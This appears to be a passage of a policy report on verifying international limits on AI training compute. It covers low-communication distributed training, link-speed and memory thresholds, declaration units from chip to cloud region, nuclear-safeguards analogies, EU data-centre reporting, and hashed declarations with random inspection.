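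The largest model that Google DeepMind has reported training with DiLoCo over real long-distance links has 12 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run used four US regions, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them, and finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Outside Google, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* mentions a DiLoCo model with 10 billion parameters. Covenant AI later trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B over the internet with a variant called SparseLoCo.

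A model can turn out somewhat worse when the groups of chips training it exchange results less often. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two groups, perplexity rose from 34.13 with an exchange at every step to 35.35 with one every 128 steps and 36.37 with one every 512. With four groups, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step, so some of these differences may be noise. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that researchers had mostly compared prediction scores and knew less about how models trained this way do on practical tasks.

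A trillion-parameter model is about 14 times as large as Covenant-72B, so these results don't show how well the method would work at that size. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method did better relative to synchronized training as models grew, so a verifier shouldn't count on the method failing at scale.

### How much data has to cross

Take a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. One exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, in each direction. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the average rate depends on how often the sites communicate:

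| Exchange | Data each way | Interval | Average rate each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 terabits | 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second |
| Every 50 steps | 16 terabits | 500 seconds | 32 gigabits per second |
| Every 500 steps | 16 terabits | 5,000 seconds | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| Every 500 steps, with 4 bits per parameter | 4 terabits | 5,000 seconds | 0.8 gigabits per second |

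A company with its own fiber could handle even the first row. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) describes a simulated 1,000 km link that carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or 0.83 terabits per second, on one wavelength of light. Two wavelengths would cover the average rate, and one fiber can carry dozens. But the chips sit idle if they have to wait for each exchange, and finishing an exchange in one second would take about 20 wavelengths.

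Sending fewer bits per value also helps. In the same simulation, moving from 16 bits to 5 tripled the number of values the link could carry. Reddy found that 5 bits were enough on a toy problem with 22,000 parameters, and that as little as 1 bit was enough early in the training of a small language model. There is still no evidence for large models late in training, although Streaming DiLoCo already uses 4 bits.

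### Link speed and memory as legal limits

Several rules and proposals use link speed to decide which chips belong together. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second, Biden's 2023 order set it at 100, and the 2024 proposal set it at 300. A trillion-parameter training run that exchanges results every 500 steps averages 3.2 gigabits per second, which is below all three thresholds. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because at 1 gigabit per second the rule would group together chips in any two offices with a good internet connection.

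The sealed pods known as fixed sets have the same weakness. The pod that would need two years to send an update after each of 100,000 steps would need only about 36 hours if it sent one every 500 steps. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that low-communication training threatens the core assumption behind such limits, and uses DiLoCo as a test case for that reason. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

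The treaty's definition of a covered chip cluster has a broader clause, which counts chips together if someone has networked them to work on the same task. That would include two sites that train one model over a slow link. But the verifier needs to know what the chips are doing before it can tell which ones belong to the cluster.

The treaty's memory limit partly addresses this problem. In DiLoCo, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. At the limit of 1,280 gigabytes, a site could hold about 80 billion parameters, before counting memory for the training data. A trillion parameters would need 16,000 gigabytes.

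A limit on speed alone would be much looser for chips like NVIDIA's H20, which is slow but has a lot of memory. About 106 H20s match the speed of 16 H100s and have over 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for about 640 billion parameters. The memory limit allows only 13 H20s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the memory limit greatly increases the money and secrecy a cheat would need for a distributed run.

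This makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. Developers can store the optimizer state in fewer bits, and some methods split one model between sites. A training run can also reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding the limit, since that is enough to train an 80-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens.

### Signs of a shared run

A verifier who suspects that two sites are training one model could start by examining the cables between them. Transformer argues that new fiber construction would be easy to track. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI likewise considers computing power easy to track in large data centers on a dedicated fiber network. Training over the ordinary internet on thousands of scattered computers is harder to track. Epoch AI finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to catch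 up with the largest training runs this decade.

Existing fiber weakens the argument about construction. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use the vast amount of dark fiber already in the United States, and Microsoft repurposed cables it had bought years earlier. Also, every large cloud provider connects its data centers, so a fiber map shows which sites could work together but not which ones do.

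Traffic volume is more informative for synchronized training than for low-communication training. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes traffic spikes that last milliseconds and can strain the network inside a data center. Synchronized training across sites would have to move terabits of data between them after every step. A low-communication run doesn't show this pattern if it sends the model in fragments. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can carry 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A verifier would have trouble distinguishing that traffic from backups and customer traffic by volume alone.

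Inspectors could also ask the operator to disconnect the link for a few minutes. A synchronized run would stall at both sites and change their power use, but a low-communication run might continue. In Google DeepMind's tests, training continued after entire groups of chips were lost, and those chips rejoined the run later.

Electricity meters can also help identify a run that spans two sites. A synchronized run should make the load at both sites rise and fall together, while two unrelated runs would have steps of different lengths and soon fall out of sync. According to an OpenAI paper on power stabilization quoted by Lockwood, one synchronized job can occupy most of a data center, or even several data centers on the same grid.

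Those swings cause problems for grid operators, so companies are trying to remove them for reasons unrelated to arms control. Microsoft adds extra work during lulls, has the chips enforce their own power limits, and stores energy on site. Even without these measures, sites that train at different speeds may have no common rhythm. A meter at each site could still detect the local rhythm of training, and the verifier would then know that both sites are training, but not whether they are training the same model.

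Chip counts can miss a training run's coordinator. In the system that Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe, the coordinator runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips. A building that housed only the coordinator would have a chip count of zero, even though every update in the run passes through it.

### Combining the sites into one account

One remedy is to treat all sites that train together as a single unit, which the IAEA's third criterion would permit. The run then appears in one ledger, and the operator doesn't have to report transfers between its own buildings.

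It is difficult to decide where the accounting unit should end. Microsoft connects the Fairwater sites to its earlier AI supercomputers and the rest of its cloud, and describes a system that assigns workloads dynamically to keep all the chips busy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fiber is technically feasible. If sites count as one unit whenever they *could* train together, and a few gigabits per second are enough, the unit soon includes everything the company owns. Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls it, which leads to the same result more directly.

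A unit that large has a large measurement error. With a million H100-equivalents, an error of 5 percentage points in utilization over a month equals 130 times the treaty's cap. The unit might also cross a border. If half of a run is in the United States and half in Japan, both states have to declare it, and neither can vouch for the other's chips.

Multi-site training also complicates designs that put AI servers inside a monitored perimeter. Cankaya promises in the 2026 draft that confidential data will not leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". In context, this refers to the evidence that the verification system collects. But if an agreement applied the same rule to the operator's own traffic, it would prevent multi-site training, because every update sent between sites contains information about a confidential model. The later proposal by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues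 to tap every outgoing cable raises a similar problem. The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving a site, but an honest multi-site run sends out results all the time.

How much a ban would hinder developers depends on what the agreement allows. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 H100s in one building can complete the largest legal run in about three days, so few developers would need a second site for training. A ban would hinder them more under an agreement that permitted the biggest runs but required tests of the finished models, because Microsoft and Google have designed their networks around training at several sites.

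Instead of prohibiting traffic across the perimeter, the verifier could approve a link between two monitored sites and put taps at both ends. Low-communication training can stay under a link-speed limit, but its outside traffic is also the easiest to record. At 3.2 gigabits per second, a month of updates in one direction comes to about 1 petabyte, which the operator can store in full for later checks. By contrast, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the network inside one of Google's largest data centers can carry 47 petabits per second.

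### Declaring each run across accounts

The other remedy leaves the physical accounts unchanged and adds a separate declaration for each training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar rule in its draft treaty, which would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. That is only about 7,000 H100 chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. An application for approval could list every participating site.

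Suppose an agreement allows large runs as long as developers declare them. A company trains the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example for 30 days, with 20,000 H100s at site A and 20,000 at site B. Site C joins with 10,000 for the last ten days. The coordinator is at site A, and the sites exchange 2 terabytes each way every 5,000 seconds. Leaving out the copy of the model that site C needs when it joins, the declaration would look like this:

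| Site | Chip-hours | Sent to other sites | Received from other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.4 million | 1,380 terabytes | 1,380 terabytes |
| B | 14.4 million | 1,036 terabytes | 1,036 terabytes |
| C | 2.4 million | 344 terabytes | 344 terabytes |
| Total | 31.2 million | 2,760 terabytes | 2,760 terabytes |

The verifier can check the chip-hours against each site's ledger and add them up. At 40 percent utilization, the run comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two data columns should also match, just as every shipment between nuclear sites should have a receipt. If site A's taps recorded 1,700 terabytes coming in for this run, about 320 terabytes would have no declared sender, and the verifier would have reason to suspect a fourth site.

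A total can match for the wrong reasons, so the verifier would also want to check some of the updates. Low-communication training divides the run into stretches that each site completes alone, with a known starting model, dataset and result. Repeating a whole stretch from site B would take about 28,000 chip-hours, far too many for routine use. Re-running a few randomly chosen steps would take far fewer, as long as the operator has saved copies of the model from within the stretch.

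Run declarations have to allow for sites that join or leave partway through. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested training with four groups of chips that were always available and up to twelve more that joined at intervals. Training took 62 percent of the usual time. The extra groups can also use a different type of chip. A developer who uses whatever chips are idle can't list the sites in advance, so the declaration would need updates during the run, perhaps daily, and a final version at the end.

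If a run is secret from the start and uses only undeclared chips, the verifier has no declaration to check and must rely on the chip ledger and on people who report the run. MIRI proposes that governments locate and track most existing AI chips as soon as an agreement begins, which would leave few for a hidden network. It also expects that a large illegal run on small clusters would need tens of thousands of separate installations and technicians to visit them. The proposed treaty would protect and reward those who reported such a run.

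## Commercial confidentiality against the detection of diversion

A company that declares a training run across three sites tells the verifier how many chip-hours to look for. Anyone else who sees the declaration learns when the company started a new model and how many chips it used. Declaring compute in smaller units, such as racks rather than campuses, makes diversion harder to hide but exposes more of the business. The choice of unit therefore depends on confidentiality as well as on measurement error and workloads that cross boundaries.

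### What each level of declaration reveals

The table covers declarations of hardware, for a company that reports at one level and gives no finer detail.

| Smallest unit declared | What a rival could learn | What the verifier can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Which models the company bought, when and from whom; how often they fail | What the chips are doing |
| Rack or pod | How many chips the company links together, and so roughly what size of model it has in mind | Swaps of identical chips within a rack |
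| Data hall or building | How fast capacity is growing, and which halls are probably for training | Moves between racks |
| Campus | Total capacity, much of which satellite images and permits already show | A shortage in one building that matches a surplus in another |
| Cloud region | Growth in one local market | Moves between sites, and losses on the way |

Declarations of use are more sensitive. If a hall runs near full load for 60 days and then goes nearly idle, a rival who sees the daily figures can guess that a new model is coming. Monthly totals would make the date harder to infer, but the verifier could not then compare a day's declared work with that day's power readings.

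A coarser accounting unit can reveal more commercially sensitive information than a finer one. Suppose a cloud provider reports that customers in one region rented 48 million chip-hours in May and 60 million in June. Investors could work out that demand there grew by 25 percent, which would be valuable to know before the quarterly results. They couldn't learn anything about sales from a list of the serial numbers of every chip in the region.

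### A shortage that disappears in the total

Suppose a campus has two buildings, each with 10,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips on the books. Inspectors count both.

| | Books | Found | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Building B | 10,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 |
| Campus | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

With an account for each building, the verifier has two discrepancies to investigate. With one account for the campus, it has none.

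The explanation may be harmless, such as the operator moving 28 racks across the site without filing a notice. The operator could instead have shipped 2,000 working chips from building A to a secret site and made up the difference with 2,000 chips in building B that it had earlier reported as scrapped. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips at the secret site would reach the draft treaty's training cap in about six days.

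Mixing chip types makes the problem worse. If 2,000 GB300s leave building A and 2,000 H100s arrive in building B, the campus still has 20,000 chips but has lost about 3,000 H100-equivalents. A campus declaration should therefore at least count chips by type.

A campus-wide list of serial numbers would expose both substitutions without having to show which building each chip is in. One in ten chips on the list is missing, so inspectors who pick 30 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The operator would have to reveal the location of only 30 chips. Inspectors still wouldn't see a harmless move between buildings, which is what the operator wanted from a campus account.

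### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, limits what information the IAEA can collect and how it can use it. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and may not pass what it learns to other states. If a state regards a design as particularly sensitive, inspectors examine the documents on the state's premises, where they are kept for later checks. On routine inspections, inspectors have access only to agreed points and the accounting records. A state can also reject a proposed inspector, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board.

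Gas centrifuge enrichment plants show how far a special material balance area around a sensitive process step can protect a secret. The design of the centrifuges and the way they are connected are valuable to competitors and to anyone seeking a nuclear weapon. Uranium enters and leaves the plant in cylinders, which inspectors can weigh and sample to draw up a balance without entering the centrifuge hall.

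Even when the balance closes, the operator could have fed undeclared uranium through the machines or reconnected the pipes to make bomb-grade material. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls between 4 and 12 times a year, depending on the plant, typically within two hours of asking. They follow an agreed route and look for changes in the piping. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium.

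Two hours is enough time to cover a sensitive machine but not to rebuild the piping. An AI operator could stop a training job and delete the files within minutes. Short-notice visits would therefore work well for finding missing or extra racks, but to learn how the chips had been used, inspectors would need records that the operator couldn't alter after the request.

### Energy reporting in the European Union

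The EU already collects figures on individual data centers that the industry wants to keep private. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report annually on each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 250 GB300 chips. Data centers on the same campus must be reported separately. But a single data center can be a "group of structures", and the regulation doesn't set a distance beyond which the structures count as a campus of separate data centers.

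The operator reports the site's total energy use, the energy used by its computing equipment, water use, floor area, server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out. It doesn't have to report the number of AI chips. Where tenants own the equipment, the operator may collect their figures anonymously. Under a treaty, this anonymity would conceal who owned the chips.

The Commission can see every report, and each country can see those from its own territory. The public gets national and EU-wide totals and averages. The database publishes an average for a type or size of data center only if the category contains at least three, because with two, each operator could work out the other's figure from its own. The national totals for energy and water have no such minimum.

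Article 5(5) of the regulation makes all figures for individual data centers confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed this clause in early 2024, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the Commission's proposal. In early 2025, someone senior at the Commission emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures secret.

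Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of the scholars, Kristina Irion, thinks officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause, as Joyner and Schmidt report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026).

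Journalists have also tried to get the figures directly. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes information requests in all 27 member states. Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026) reports that Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention in September 2026, and that a committee was due to rule in November on whether it was admissible.

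Earlier that month, the European Commission had published a new rating scheme in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Each data center would get a public label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters, gives August 15, 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. The confidentiality clause remains, according to WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page that lists November 9 as the deadline for members of the Parliament to object.

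The energy grade depends on the ratio of total power to IT power, so a site that draws 12 megawatts for 10 megawatts of equipment gets the same grade as one that draws 600 for 500. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that such ratios "conceal more than they reveal". The ratio also wouldn't help a verifier find hidden chips, since adding 2,000 chips and their share of the cooling leaves it unchanged.

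The published totals are no better for detecting diversion. Stanciuc gives the Commission's total for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours. A secret 100-megawatt data center running all year would use 0.88 terawatt-hours, about 4 percent of that total. Nobody would notice it was missing, because only 36 percent of eligible data centers have reported, and the Commission considers only 80 percent of the reported data reliable.

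Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials fear operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. The officials may be right, but most operators haven't reported even with the confidentiality clause in place, so a promise of secrecy isn't enough to produce complete declarations.

The EU dispute is about what the public can see, and the regulator has the detailed figures either way. A treaty could copy that arrangement by giving building-level data to the verifier and publishing national totals. It should not copy the EU's exemption for military sites. The law firm Philip Lee writes that operators don't have to report data centers that serve only defense and civil protection. Under the stricter rules of nuclear safeguards, a state can withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use without explaining the work, but it must keep the IAEA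 informed of the total quantity and composition of that material. The same rule for AI would keep military chips in the national total.

### Hashed declarations and random challenges

An operator can commit to a detailed declaration without showing it to anyone. The tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backward from the string to the file. A declaration could work like this:

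1. The operator writes a record for each rack, with its location, its serial numbers and the date.
2. It adds a long random number to each record, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The verifier picks a few racks at random, and the operator hands over those records and their random numbers.
5. The verifier hashes them again to confirm that they match, and inspectors compare the records with the racks.

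In symbols, the operator sends

c = H(record, r)

where H is the hash function and r is the random number.

In the two-building example, building A has records for about 139 racks, 28 of which are missing. If the verifier opens 10 records, it has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing rack, and the operator discloses 7 percent of the building's layout. If the operator had instead taken a few chips from every rack, opening any one record would expose the shortage.

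Inspectors can't find the surplus in building B by opening records, because the extra racks have none. They also have to pick racks on the floor and ask for the matching entries. If 28 of 167 racks are undeclared, picking 10 at random gives inspectors an 85 percent chance of finding at least one. Accountants check warehouse stock both from records to items and from items to records for the same reason.

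The verifier still learns how many racks there are, unless the operator adds dummy records, and it sees more of them with each round of challenges. If it challenged 10 random racks every quarter, it would see about 78 percent of building A's racks at least once in five years. A hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the operator filed it. The operator can hash a false record as easily as a true one, so the verifier has to visit the rack to check that the record is true.

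Hashes are especially useful for keeping the timing of training runs confidential. A developer could file a hash of its declaration on the day a run starts and reveal the declaration six months later, when the model is already on sale. The verifier would know that the developer wrote the declaration before the run, and rivals would have had no warning. This wouldn't be enough for an agreement that aims to stop dangerous runs before they finish.

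Hash functions are widely used in software, but hashed declarations of AI hardware are still a proposal. So are the hashed traffic records in Cankaya's design for monitored pods. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear warheads in 2019, but no treaty has used it.

Random challenges have a better record. Under New START, when American or Russian inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Because the host didn't know which missile they would choose, it had to declare the correct number for every one.

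### Yes-or-no answers

A verifier could learn even less from a device that reads the full inventory and reports only the result of an agreed check, such as whether every building is within 10 chips of its declared total. The example campus would fail this check, but the verifier wouldn't know whether three trays or 2,000 chips were missing, so the agreement would need a rule for what inspectors may ask next.

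Repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a confidential number. A verifier who can ask "Is it more than 10,000?", then "Is it more than 15,000?", and keep halving the range can find any number up to 20,000 in at most 15 questions. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

Both sides also have to trust the device. The operator may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the verifier may suspect that it shows a pass whatever it measures. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem for plutonium from dismantled weapons between 1996 and 2002. They built prototype instruments that showed only whether an item passed, but never used them under an agreement.

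Cryptography can replace part of the device. With some kinds of commitment, the verifier can add up numbers it can't see:

C(a) × C(b) = C(a + b)

The operator commits to a figure for each building, and the verifier multiplies the commitments to check that the hidden figures add up to the declared campus total. The mathematics is well established, but its use for chip declarations is still only an idea. The check also wouldn't catch the cheat in the example, because the declared figures of 10,000 and 10,000 do add up, so somebody would still have to count the chips in at least one building.

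### Checking on the owner's premises

The nuclear rule on sensitive designs suggests a simpler approach. The operator would keep its full inventory on a computer inside the building. Inspectors would read it there, compare it with the racks and take away only notes that both sides have reviewed.

Inspectors would still remember what they saw, such as how the operator arranges its racks and cools them. The operator could cover some equipment, as New START allowed for warheads. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades, so it needs no new technology, but no AI agreement has set it up.

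The main weakness of keeping each building's inventory on site is that nobody can check whether the same serial numbers also appear in the inventory of a building 500 km away. Serial numbers should therefore go to a central registry, while this method works better for records that concern only one site, such as floor plans and logs of what each rack was running.

### What companies object to

DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, another law firm's commentary, calls confidentiality and commercial sensitivity the most notable challenge in the EU's reporting rules. Those rules cover energy, water and general server capacity. A company can argue that a list of its AI chips is far more valuable to competitors than that information, and that a list with addresses would also help thieves and saboteurs. A leak can't be undone, and the inspectors may include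 citizens of the country where its main rivals are based.

The verifier replies that nobody can confirm a limit on chips without learning how many there are. Chip manufacturers already know what their direct customers have bought. Much of the information about the largest sites, such as Colossus 2, is public anyway. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports more transparency as long as it can protect confidential business information, so the disagreement is partly about which information counts as confidential.

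The reply seems convincing for the number and type of chips at large sites. It is weaker for small sites that outsiders haven't found, and weakest for records of use, because the timing of a training run or a customer's orders can be valuable to a competitor and isn't visible from orbit. An agreement could therefore require a full hardware inventory for each building, but let records of use stay hashed or on the premises until the verifier has a reason to open them.

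Companies might also ask to delay their reports, since most commercial secrets lose value as they age. INFCIRC/153 gives states up to 30 days after the end of a month to report that month's inventory changes. If an AI agreement copied that rule, an operator who moved 2,000 GB300s on June 1 could wait until July 30 to report it. By then, the chips could have done enough computation to reach the draft treaty's training cap ten times.

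## One hypothetical developer accounted for in five ways

The hypothetical developer in this section owns 300,000 H100s on two campuses, North and South, 80 km apart. Each campus has three buildings, and each building holds 50,000 chips in racks of 40. The developer rents out a fifth of its capacity to cloud customers and uses the rest itself. Its service map places both campuses in one cloud region.

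Consider three events, each on its own:

- Missing chips: 3,000 working chips leave building N1, on the North campus, for a secret site. They make up 6 percent of the building's chips, 2 percent of the campus's and 1 percent of the region's.
- A secret run: without declaring it, the company does 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 30 days on chips that stay in N1. At 40 percent MFU, that is about 20 percent of what the building can do in a month, 6.5 percent for the campus and 3 percent for the region.
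- A split run: the company declares a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and does half of it in N1 and half in S1, on the South campus. This is legal, but the accounts should still show one run and not two.

Assume inspectors count chips every quarter and the company declares its use of them every month. Each account also includes monitoring suited to its boundary: daily location pings for chips, power and traffic meters for racks, a monitored loading bay for buildings, guards at the gate for campuses, and billing records for the region.

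| Event | Unit | What changes in the account | Who could see it, and how soon | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | Chip | 3,000 serial numbers stop answering pings | Registrar, within a day | Network fault or power cut |
| | Rack | 75 racks drop to zero | Verifier, from the meters, within a day | Maintenance |
| | Building | 6% of the chips leave | Monitors at the loading bay, the same day | Return to the manufacturer for repair |
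| | Campus | 2% of the chips leave | Guards, the same day if they search trucks; otherwise inspectors, at the next count | Transfer to the South campus |
| | Region | 1% of the chips leave | Inspectors, at the next count | Chips on the road between campuses |
| Secret run | Chip | Nothing | Nobody | None needed |
| | Rack | About 244 racks are busy with no declared job | Verifier, within days | Permitted work that nobody recorded |
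| | Building | 20% of output is unexplained | Verifier, at the end of the month | Declared work ran less efficiently than expected |
| | Campus | 6.5% is unexplained, which is within the error | Probably nobody | The same |
| | Region | 3% is unexplained, which is within the error | The provider, at once; the verifier, probably never | Idle time |
| Split run | Chip | Nothing | Nobody | None needed |
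| | Rack | About 390 racks are training | Verifier, within days | Many unrelated jobs |
| | Building | N1 and S1 each show half a run | Verifier, at the end of the month | Two separate models |
| | Campus | North and South each show half a run | Verifier, at the end of the month | Two separate models |
| | Region | One job of 11.2 million chip-hours | The provider, at once; the verifier, at the end of the month | Two jobs that the same team ran together |

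### Missing chips: how soon the verifier knows

Chip counts are nearly exact, so all five accounts eventually come up 3,000 chips short, but after different delays. At 40 percent of peak speed, 3,000 H100s take about ten days to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the training cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Monitors at N1's loading bay would notice 75 racks on the day they left. If the verifier had to wait three months for the next count, the chips could have reached the cap nine times.

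It also matters because the chips are hard to find once they are gone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, and 3,000 H100s with cooling would draw roughly 5. The company could also scatter them in clusters of 16, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. If the cluster had its own meter, grid data would almost always reveal it, because it runs day and night. A cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer, such as a factory, is not directly detectable.

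Pings would reveal missing chips at least as quickly as checks at the loading bay, but a network fault in N1 would also stop thousands of chips from responding. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists two checks that could show whether the chips are still there. In a video walkthrough, the auditor tells someone inside the building where to point the camera. In a random return request, the owner must send back particular chips at short notice. IAPS considers walkthroughs relatively established and return requests novel.

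The company wouldn't gain much by taking 500 chips from each of its six buildings instead of 3,000 from one. If inspectors check 50 random serial numbers in every building, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip either way.

### The secret run: how much the error can hide

Whether the verifier can detect the secret run depends on the size of the accounting unit. Suppose the verifier's estimate of utilization could be off by 5 percentage points. Over a month, that error equals 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one building, so the verifier would notice a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The error grows to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a campus and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the region, and either is large enough to hide the run.

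Power readings support the same conclusion. If the single-chip results of Kimpson and colleagues hold for whole sites, hidden work of up to 5.9 percent of peak capacity could go undetected at best. The secret run is 7.8 percent of N1's peak, so power readings might reveal it there. It is only 2.6 percent of the campus's peak and 1.3 percent of the region's, so it could go undetected at either level.

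The building loses this advantage if the company spreads the secret run across all six buildings. At about 1,600 chips per building, the run takes up only 3 percent of each building's output, well within the error. Smaller units don't help, because the company could spread the run over every rack it owns. Spreading can therefore hide missing computation, though it does little to hide missing chips.

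Spreading the run has a drawback for the company, because the six parts have to exchange updates. If the verifier records all traffic at each data center's outside link, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, the company has to match that traffic to declared work. But if the company is also doing the declared split run, it can attribute the traffic to that run, because N1 and S1 already exchange updates legally. The verifier would then have to work out how much traffic the declared run needs and ask about the rest.

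The other remedy is to look for AI training directly, with sensors on racks or chips. The innocent explanation for an alarm is then that the detector is flagging some kind of permitted work that inspectors never recorded. Kimpson tested this on one chip by training the detector and setting its alarm threshold without any recordings of idle time. The detector was then in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time, which makes it useless, though the failure is easy to notice.

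A different mistake was worse. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to teach the detector what permitted work looks like, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Inspectors can catch this mistake by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of this known training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent.

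### The split run: one model or two

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each half of the split run uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a verifier with only building or campus accounts could mistake the run for two models below the threshold. The regional account shows one model above it. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to make sure developers haven't avoided a threshold by splitting runs across reporting boundaries.

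The region does well here partly because of how the example is set up. If the South campus were 500 km away in another region, each regional account would show half the run too. The split run is also the company's own work, so no customer has a bill to compare with the company's records.

### Scores on the four nuclear criteria

The IAEA's criteria for material balance areas cover accuracy, containment, combining areas and protecting sensitive steps. The scores below are judgments about this developer, and some would change for a company with different buildings or more tenants.

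| Unit | Accuracy | Containment | Combining | Protecting secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Fair: the count is nearly exact, but there is no balance of use | Poor: nothing encloses a single chip | Good: serial numbers add up to any larger total | Fair: reveals purchases but not workloads |
| Rack | Good: has its own meters and the smallest error in FLOP | Fair: seals and taps fit, but technicians keep opening racks | Fair: 7,500 accounts to merge, and vendors change the size | Poor: shows how the company links its chips |
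| Building | Fair: the error is below 10²⁵ FLOP a month, but not by much | Good: walls, few doors and one loading bay | Good: walls stay put, and totals add up by campus | Fair: reveals growth, but one hall can be a special area |
| Campus | Poor: the error is above 10²⁵ FLOP a month | Fair: has a fence and gates, but chips can move between buildings unreported | Good: only two accounts to merge | Good: outsiders can already see much of it |
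| Region | Poor: has the largest error | Poor: public roads run between its buildings | Fair: already a combination, but the provider can redraw it | Fair: hides the layout but reveals sales |

The building is the only unit not rated "poor" on any criterion, which is some evidence in its favor. But the criteria have no official weights, so a company that cared mostly about secrecy would choose the campus, and a verifier who cared mostly about use might insist on racks.

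Rating the building's accuracy as "fair" is also generous by nuclear standards. For one class of US plants, the eCFR requires the standard error of a balance to stay below 0.125 percent of the active inventory. An error of 5 percentage points in a utilization of 40 percent is a relative error of 12.5 percent, a hundred times that limit.

### Accounts inside accounts

Instead of picking one unit, the parties could combine several and use each for the questions it suits best. They could count chips inside buildings, group the buildings by campus, and have the company declare its chip use for each training run across all the sites involved.

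Several published proposals come close to this. Koopmanschap and Barten list the methods in eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five combine a registry with on-site inspectors and some way of approving or checking individual training runs. The draft treaty, perhaps the clearest case, would track chips from production onward, put larger clusters in monitored facilities, and set its limits per training run. But a list of methods isn't a design for nested accounts, because it doesn't specify how the totals should fit together.

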